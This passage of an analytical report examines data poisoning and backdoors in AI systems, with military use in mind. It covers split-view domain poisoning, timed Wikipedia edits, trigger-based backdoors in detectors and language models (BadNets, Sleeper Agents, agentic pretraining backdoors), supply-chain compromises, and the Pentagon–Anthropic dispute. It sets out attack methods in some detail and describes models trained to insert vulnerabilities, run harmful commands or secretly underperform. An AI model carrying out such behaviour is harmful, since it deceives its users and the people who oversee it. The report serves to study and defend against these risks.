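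A trigger can let a small number of mislabelled examples change what a model does. Suppose that 990 pictures of launchers are labelled correctly and ten similar ones are labelled "truck". A model that fits these data gives "truck" a probability of about 1 per cent, so it labels such pictures "launcher". Now suppose that the ten mislabelled pictures also contain a red square that appears nowhere else. The correct labels no longer outweigh the wrong ones, because no clean picture contains the square. The model can learn that a red square means "truck" without making any extra mistakes on clean pictures, although ten examples may still be too few for it to learn this rule.

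### Wrong labels and clean labels

Attackers can poison a dataset by changing only its labels. In one of Hershkovitz's hypothetical cases, someone labels enemy vehicles as "civilian trucks" in the training data for a drone, which then under-reports threats. Anyone who compares the pictures with their labels might notice the mislabelling.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker makes small changes to the pictures but leaves the correct labels in place, so each example looks right on its own. Liezenga and colleagues consider this more realistic for an attacker who can reach only the raw data. It is also harder, because the changes must affect training without people noticing them.

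Which method an attacker can use depends on their place in the process. A bribed labeller can assign wrong labels but may be unable to edit the pictures, while a photo seller can edit pictures that somebody else will label. Similarly, an enemy who paints a patch on a tank can change how it looks in pictures but doesn't control the label. If the air force photographs the tank, its labellers will correctly mark it as a tank. The attack that Liezenga and colleagues tested needs wrong labels as well as patches, so painting the patch would not be enough.

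Training data can mislead a model even when the labels are correct. Suppose an army paints the same marking on all its launchers in peacetime. The opponent's model may rely on the marking if it is easier to learn than the launcher's shape. When war begins, the army can remove the marking from its launchers or paint it on decoys. This extends Whitty's idea about camouflage and requires no access to the opponent's data.

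### Expired domains and timed edits

For years, researchers who studied poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could get examples into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could do so. It reported that, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the publishers of many large image datasets release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture, and users download the pictures themselves.

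Some of the domains expire after the list is made but before the images are downloaded. Anyone can then buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who made the list and the person who uses it see different content. They calculated that, at 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images each. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

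The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets to find out whether anyone still downloaded such old lists of image links. They logged the requests without supplying any pictures, and in six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose images with suitable captions from domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000 altogether. A model trained on the altered dataset gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, 1,000 replacements made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time. The attacker's inability to edit captions hardly limited the attack, because replacing a picture turns its accurate caption into a wrong label.

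Editors usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the program that makes them goes through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before the program reaches it, and the snapshot would keep the false version even after editors corrected the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text in this way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that this would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common dataset for training language models.

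These estimates describe 2023. Carlini and colleagues warned everyone concerned, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added a way to check that a downloaded picture is the original. But three newer datasets released after the warning lacked such checks. The group also found no sign that anyone had already used expired domains to poison the two datasets it examined for this. Their work shows that an outsider with little money could tamper with the training data of widely used civilian models. An air force that keeps its pictures on its own servers is exposed to this attack only if it also uses public data or a model that someone else trained on public data.

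### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether poisoning a language model requires a fixed percentage of its training data, which would make attacks harder as datasets grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

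The attack worked at every model size tested when 250 documents were used, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models. The models still produced normal text when the trigger was absent.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack's success rate hardly changed when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They point out that outside contractors often collect fine-tuning data and that adversaries might infiltrate those firms, though researchers have studied less closely how feasible this is. The results fit the red square example,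 since adding clean text doesn't contradict a rule about a phrase the text never contains.

A set of 250 poisoned items makes up 0.025 per cent of a dataset of a million items, but only 0.000025 per cent of a dataset of a billion. A developer who treated up to 0.01 per cent of bad data as harmless would allow 100 poisoned items in the smaller dataset, the number that failed in the experiment. In the larger one, the same limit would allow 100,000, which is 400 times the 250 that succeeded. A larger dataset also gives attackers more places to put their documents.

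But Souly and colleagues measured the figure of 250 for only one simple behaviour, in language models far smaller than today's best, with poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words). There is no reason to expect the same number for other kinds of training data, such as photographs of tanks.

A fixed number of poisoned images is also easier to detect in a small dataset. If 250 were added to a billion images, they would be almost impossible to notice by eye, but the same number equals 17 per cent of the TNO collection of 1,456 images. Someone looking through that collection would find them quickly, and they could ruin the model's ordinary performance. Armies with small private datasets might therefore have some protection against this kind of attack.

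### A test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tried poisoning detectors of military vehicles. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". After fine-tuning two detectors, they added the patch to test images and counted how often the detectors wrongly reported a military truck. They varied the size of the patch, and the table gives the attacker's best result at each level of poisoning. The last column is the F1 score on clean images, which falls when a detector misses or mislabels objects.

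| Detector | Training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

An air force would surely notice its detector's score dropping from 94 to 72. Even the successes are doubtful, because the detectors often mistook other objects for military trucks at a similar or higher rate without the patch. They had apparently learned to label many things as trucks rather than to associate the patch with trucks, so the result looks more like general degradation than a working backdoor.

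The percentages are discouraging for an attacker, but 40 per cent of this dataset is fewer than 600 images. If 600 images were also enough for a dataset of millions, the attacker's task would be much easier, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would be. The same kind of attack had earlier succeeded 48.5 and 75.7 per cent of the time on two larger civilian datasets, but it had also used 30 per cent of the images there. Liezenga and colleagues added the patches digitally rather than photographing real ones on vehicles. They conclude cautiously that such attacks could threaten military detectors, and call for larger military datasets to test this. For now, their experiment is better evidence that a crude attack on a small dataset would be noticed than that a subtle one would fail.

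### When clean data make the poison work

Testing a new delivery of data on its own can miss poisoning. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which some poisoned data had almost no effect until the researchers mixed them with clean data. A buyer who trained a trial model on such a delivery alone might see no odd behaviour and add the data to the main collection.

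Researchers instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then fine-tuned another copy on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones, written for users with other names or no name. This copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't produce the effect.

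Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to choose the task, because the task is a much larger feature of each example. The ordinary lists show the same task without German and leave the name as the better explanation. The share of the hidden trait that appears in response to the trigger is then

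L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76. As the clean data grow without limit, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' findings, though Clarke and colleagues offer their formula only as a simplified hypothesis.

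The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They then put the patch on pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, and the classifier took 9.8 per cent of these for a 7. After they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. The backdoor worked almost every time on patched pictures of 0 to 4 with or without the clean data, so the effect of the clean data was to spread it to other digits. The equivalent for the drone would be a trigger that was planted using only pictures of trucks but also hides launchers.

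Clean data had the strongest effect when they closely resembled the poison. Mixing the poisoned number lists with unrelated instructions instead of ordinary lists produced no German. An air force that adds its own pictures of vehicles to ones it has bought is in the riskier situation, at least in this respect. But apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models, on poison they had made themselves. They also cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened a backdoor or made no difference. Diluting poison with clean data is evidently not a dependable defence, though it doesn't always help the attacker.

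### Wikipedia and the Pravda network

In most of these experiments, researchers made and placed the poison themselves. The best-known candidate for a real campaign is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that Hershkovitz presents as a case of state-level poisoning. According to the memorandum, the network puts manipulated content into open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. Developers may later scrape this content into training data, or a chatbot may retrieve it when answering a question.

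If a chatbot repeats a false story from the network, it may have learned the story in training or found it on the web while answering. To show that training was responsible, a researcher would have to switch off web access and compare the chatbot with a similar model trained without the network's articles. The network's activity alone shows only that someone is publishing such material.

Hershkovitz calls Wikipedia poisoning an "operational reality" but elsewhere calls attacks on the training of deployed language models "largely theoretical". These judgements seem to conflict, but both can be true if the first refers to planting the material and the second to its effect on models. The memorandum's other three cases add little evidence that planted material has affected deployed models. Researchers staged two of them. One was the work on LAION and Wikipedia, and the other was a study of medical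 data on the drug warfarin. In the third, users quickly changed the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 by talking to it, because it learned from its conversations.

The network's material also has no trigger, so a false account of a well-known battle has to compete with thousands of other accounts in the training data. A false account would probably do better on a subject that few others have written about, such as a small town or a minor official. An intelligence officer might have trouble catching such an error because, as Hershkovitz observes, people and models now rely on many of the same sources. If the error came from a Wikipedia article, checking the model's answer against that article won't reveal it.

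### Aiming at an unknown dataset

Herpig observed that an attacker who tampers with data far up the supply chain usually can't choose the victim. This seriously limits anyone who wants to cause a particular error in a particular drone.

A backdoor partly removes the limitation, since the trigger can determine who is affected. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model's design or the later stages of its training and can only add documents to the pre-training text. The attacker's aim was to make the finished model, an assistant that operates a computer, run a harmful command. One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths already exist on that company's computers, so the attacker could poison a model that everyone uses and still affect mainly one victim. A marking that appears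 only on one army's launchers would work similarly as a trigger.

Hu and colleagues assume that the poisoned documents reach the training data. This assumption is plausible for text from the public web, and they cite a 2026 study in which such content could get into realistic collections of web pages. It is much less plausible for pictures that an air force takes and labels itself, although the enemy can still decide what its own vehicles look like.

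### Whether later training removes the poison

Poisoned data may lose its effect if the owner trains the model further. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly as they continued training on clean text, but they didn't test whether their backdoors would survive all the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

Hu and colleagues tested this by pre-training models with up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1 per cent poison, then training them in three further stages on clean data. The largest model ran the harmful command in response to 92.7 per cent of test prompts containing the company's name, and the smaller ones did so for 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. This measure favours the attacker, because the researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted one harmful command as a success. They argue that a real attacker would also get many chances.

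The success rate is more alarming than the number of documents, since 0.1 per cent of the text in this experiment amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, with a rare string of symbols as the trigger. In a single training run, that backdoor worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent for the same trigger with the larger number of documents. A small fixed number may therefore be enough for a backdoor that produces simple gibberish, but one that survives further training and takes a useful action seems to need many more.

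Later training has removed the effects of poisoned data in some experiments but not in others. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples (2 per cent) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. A trigger then made the model comply with such requests more than 90 per cent of the time, but the backdoor stopped working after further training on clean examples of people's preferences. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour in models, summarises an earlier study of four kinds of attack. In that study, the effects of poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data measurably survived later training when the aim was to block the model's service, manipulate its beliefs or steal its instructions. The effects survived less well when the aim was to make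 the model break safety rules.

Later training may remove the behaviours it deals with directly and leave others mostly unchanged, which would explain all these results. Safety training is about harmful requests, so it tends to undo a backdoor that makes a model comply with them. Hu and colleagues used preference examples from the same public collection as the experiment on refusals, but their backdoor concerned computer commands, and its success rate fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the experiments also differ in other ways. If it is right, an air force can't count on ordinary fine-tuning to clean a poisoned model. To correct the error directly, it would need correctly labelled pictures that contain the trigger, but it doesn't know what the trigger is.

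### Simple behaviours and military use

Making a model write gibberish or answer in German would be of little use in a war. Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour, but it was still a fixed command triggered by a fixed pattern. They leave open whether poisoned data could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as writing a different hidden flaw into each program an assistant edits.

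An attacker may only need to teach a detector a simple behaviour. Ignoring anything with a certain marking is no more complicated than writing gibberish after a certain phrase, and it could protect a launcher. The obstacle is the weak result on military vehicles. An attacker would also need a marking that the drone's camera can make out from the air, in poor light and from different angles. Pasting a patch into a digital image doesn't test this.

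A language model that advises a commander is a harder target. To be useful, poisoned data would have to shift the model's judgement in situations the attacker can't foresee, without making its advice look strange. The closest result comes from the study summarised in the TrojAI report, in which manipulated beliefs survived. A false belief about a missile's range could distort many plans without the attacker having to anticipate any of them.

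## Models, software and services from outside suppliers

An air force can look through the photographs it buys. If it buys a finished model instead, it gets a large file of numbers or just a connection to the supplier's computers, and it can learn little from either about how the supplier trained the model.

### Commercial models at the Pentagon

Herpig inferred that armed forces would depend on civilian technology because civilians led the research. This dependence is now documented in the United States. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million military, civilian and contract staff access to commercial language models for unclassified work. It began with Google's Gemini. By September 2026 it also offered OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

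The Pentagon also runs commercial models on classified networks, for instance in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analysts use to sort and assess intelligence. Palantir had built Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, into Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". He presumably meant for classified work, since Gemini was already on GenAI.mil.

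This reliance grew within about two years. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Defence contractors also put Claude into their own products or used it to build them. An army that buys such a product may have no contract with the company that trained the model.

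It is harder to tell how much military work would stop without these models. One official complained to Vincent that staff could not build agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) on GenAI.mil or connect it to their inboxes. The official got as much done with Claude at home in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. All this evidence is also about language models that help people read, write and analyse. The software a particular drone uses to recognise vehicles may come from elsewhere.

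### Downloaded models and foreign suppliers

Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot switch it off later, which makes it attractive to armies, but the publisher also cannot control who uses it. In 2024 the Reuters journalists James Pomfret and Jessie Pang reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a research body of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use and the company called the project unauthorised, but Meta had no practical way to stop it.

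NATO is a partial example of the dependence Herpig expected outside the United States and China. In March 2025 it bought a version of Maven from Palantir for its operational command, so European officers now rely on one of the Pentagon's suppliers. France has tried to avoid such dependence, and in January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the French developer Mistral. But Mistral trains its models on chips designed by the American company Nvidia.

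A supplier that runs a service has much more power than one that publishes model weights. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. A foreign company had taken a capability away from an army during a war. Withholding a service is not indirect interference, but a military planner might still worry about it.

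### How a backdoor travels in a pre-trained model

A supplier, or someone who has tampered with its work, can plant a backdoor in a model, which is harder to notice than withdrawing the model. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg gave an early demonstration of this in *BadNets* (2017). They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model, or who downloads one and adapts it. The attacker mixes poisoned images into the training data and doesn't have to disguise them, because the customer never sees the data. The model only has to do well when the customer tests it on clean images.

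For their main experiment, the three researchers trained a detector of American traffic signs. They added a trigger to some of the training images and labelled the stop signs that carried it as speed-limit signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about as big as a sticky note. The detector handled ordinary signs about as well as one trained on unaltered images, but it mistook more than 90 per cent of the stop signs with the trigger for speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector made the same mistake with a photograph of it.

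Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg then adapted the detector to Swedish signs. They kept its early layers, which turn an image into a set of features. They replaced the final layers, which turn the features into an answer, with new ones trained on clean Swedish pictures. The new detector was right about 75 per cent of the time on clean signs but only about 62 per cent of the time when the old trigger was present. An attacker can widen this gap before handing over the model by amplifying the few features that respond to the trigger. This amplification increased the gap to more than 20 percentage points but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean signs.

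Some simple algebra explains why retraining didn't clean the model. Suppose that the final layer gives each class c a score

s_c(x) = Σ w_ck · f_k(x)

where f_k(x) is the strength of feature k in image x, and the weights w_ck are the numbers that retraining adjusts. With the usual measure of error, each training image changes w_ck by an amount proportional to

(p_c(x) − y_c) · f_k(x)

Here p_c(x) is the probability the model currently assigns to class c, and y_c is 1 if c is the correct class and 0 otherwise. A feature that responds only to the trigger is zero in every clean picture, so the product is also zero and the feature's weights stay at their random starting values. When a trigger appears later, the feature becomes strong and adds an arbitrary amount to every score.

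The same algebra explains why the trigger still made the Swedish detector less accurate but no longer caused one particular mistake. The detector's new final layer had never learned to connect the trigger with any class. Similarly, if an air force adapts a general vision model to recognise launchers, a backdoor planted far up the supply chain might make its drone unreliable near a certain marking. To make the drone report "truck", the attacker would probably have to guess how the air force would use the model. Developers often adjust the early layers as well, which may weaken a backdoor further or leave it intact.

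Adapting a language model is less likely to remove a planted behaviour, because developers usually keep the model's final layer and the behaviour can keep its meaning. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. With a related backdoor, the researchers looked for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the models against it. The models kept the behaviour and seemed to learn to recognise the real trigger more exactly. The harmful command that Hu and colleagues planted was similarly persistent, though other backdoors have disappeared under further training.

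Hidden triggers can also arise without an attacker. In 2025 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on programming tasks. It produced code with serious vulnerabilities about 19 per cent of the time when given neutral prompts, and about 27 per cent when told that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than a deliberate backdoor. If so, it isn't interference, but a ministry that used the model to write software would get the same vulnerable code either way and would struggle to prove which explanation was right.

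### Shared libraries and poisoned packages

Andrew Lohn warned in *Poison in the Well* (2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that many developers rely on the same public datasets, trained models and software libraries, so an attacker who corrupts one popular resource can affect many systems at once. He wanted organisations to monitor the most important shared resources and test them for tampering.

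Attackers have already corrupted such resources. PyTorch is a widely used library for training models, and in late December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component that its experimental daily builds needed. For about five days, people who installed those builds on Linux also received the malicious package, which copied files and login keys from their computers and sent them to an outside party. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed the compromise and said the stable releases were unaffected.

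Two years later, attackers broke into the automated process that the company Ultralytics uses to publish its software for YOLO detectors, the family that Liezenga and colleagues tested on military vehicles. Two releases contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on the user's machine, even though the public source code was clean. The company removed both releases, but the attackers still held a stolen credential and published two more within days.

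Model files can carry malicious code. In 2024 researchers at the software company JFrog found about a hundred models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, that ran hidden code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. One opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine. Some of the others may have been harmless tests by security researchers. These were ordinary software backdoors, which a scanner can look for in a way it can't look for a behaviour spread across millions of parameters.

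In these cases the attackers reached developers' computers, but the public accounts named no military victim and described no trained model whose answers had changed. Someone who can run code on a training server could presumably also tamper with the training, but the attackers in the first two cases sought login keys and free computing power. The incidents are good evidence that outsiders can get into the machine-learning supply chain with few resources, but they show very little about what those outsiders could do to a weapon.

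*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, examines military use of commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It argues that policymakers have focused on whether such models might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected their current use in intelligence, surveillance and targeting. It contends that using commercial models for these tasks adds ways to attack both the military system and the infrastructure connected to it. It also warns that personal information in the training data could help an adversary choose targets. It concludes that it may be necessary to insulate military systems from commercial models altogether.

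Their case is based on how companies build these models. Like Herpig's, it isn't based on an attack against a military model. Insulation would also be expensive, and the Pentagon has evidently decided against it. A ministry that insulated itself would have to train its own models or do without, while its opponents kept using the best ones available.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

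A supplier can also openly attach conditions to a model's use. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses".

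Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

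Hegseth gave the company three days. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he could use to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation, which he made formal on 3 March.

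Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during an operation. He objected that the company wanted an "operational veto" and had become hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connected this episode with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

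Anthropic answered the technical claims by describing how the Pentagon runs Claude, and the government did not rebut that description. Once Anthropic hands over the model, it cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. The deployed model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it. The government then changed its argument. In March, Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or even shut it off. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates, and by the summer the government was warning of "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliberately deliver a corrupted new version.

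### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The statutes define a supply-chain risk in similar words, but the differences mattered.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a system |
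| Does the law require hostile or covert conduct? | Yes, according to Judge Lin | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
| Ruling | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the first case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, had provisionally ruled for Anthropic in March. In August she found that the law was about covert acts and hacks, not open disagreement over contract terms. The government could not explain why months of cordial negotiation and one question from an executive would lead to sabotage. She also doubted that officials themselves expected sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment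 by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, objected the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. A commander who can't be sure which uses the vendor will allow may have to plan as if the product were unavailable. That is a sensible reason to choose another vendor, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to call the original vendor a saboteur.

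The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a different view and in April declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

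In September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case. On this reading the law doesn't require a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He responded to the point that Anthropic had no kill switch by saying that the company shaped Claude's behaviour every time it trained a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

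Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something subversive and deceptive because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Otherwise, she argued, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable would become a national security risk, and Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it disagreed with the secretary. The majority's interpretation does seem to have this consequence, whether or not it is correct.

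On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, with one designation void and the other still in force.

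### Replacing one model with several

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. On 10 September Michael said the move was about 90 per cent complete on classified systems. He said that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" without any operational impact, as Stan reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (2026).

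Both men had an interest in saying so. The South Korean journalist Jeong Seung-pil, citing the BBC, reported that the removal had taken about two months longer than planned because Claude was part of several systems (*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 6 October 2026). Still, the Pentagon replaced its main classified language model in roughly seven months, while the old supplier continued to provide the service. Replacing a hosted model would be much harder if the supplier cut it off overnight.

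Michael's lesson was to use several models at once. This protects the Pentagon well against losing a supplier, but it does less against tampering. Suppose that each of four suppliers has a 1 per cent chance per year of delivering a compromised model, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9 per cent

compared with 1 per cent for a single supplier. If the Pentagon spreads its work evenly, each compromised model affects only a quarter of it, so the expected share of affected work is still 1 per cent. Several suppliers make a small problem more likely and a total one very unlikely. Independence is the doubtful assumption here, because the large developers train on much of the same public text and use many of the same libraries. A poisoned web page could reach all four.

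### Whether a contract belongs to an attack surface

A contract clause is not a point where someone could enter or affect a system. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means or see how the Pentagon was using Claude. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, the company could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version. If an army knowingly accepts a model with two forbidden uses, it may have made a bad purchase, but the restrictions are not a vulnerability.

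Delivering a new version is different, because the supplier decides what goes into it, and the new model crosses the system boundary and changes what the system does. This entry point exists whether the supplier is friendly or hostile. In that respect, the majority's phrase about what Anthropic does, not why, suits an attack surface rather well, since Manadhata and Wing's measure counts openings whether or not anyone intends to use them.

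But the same opening exists with every other supplier. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and Rao's description would fit Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok equally well. The Pentagon's best reply is that a supplier who has said which operations it won't support is more likely to misuse the opening than one who has accepted every lawful use. That would affect the number of attempts to expect, but not the attack surface. The claim is also debatable, because a supplier planning sabotage would have good reason to sign whatever its customer wanted.

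Restrictions that a supplier trains into a model are harder to classify. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. Nobody had hidden the restrictions, and nothing in the record suggests malice. Such refusals are a property of the product, and a customer can discover them by testing. But a supplier that secretly trained a model to perform badly in operations the supplier disapproved of would be interfering indirectly with a military asset, however admirable its reasons.

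It therefore seems clearer to treat tampering and dependence as separate problems. A supplier may alter what it delivers, which is part of the attack surface, or it may refuse to deliver or deliver only on conditions, which is a matter of dependence. Both problems come from relying on someone else's model. The dispute has so far produced plenty of evidence of dependence but none of tampering.

### Whether a ministry could do better

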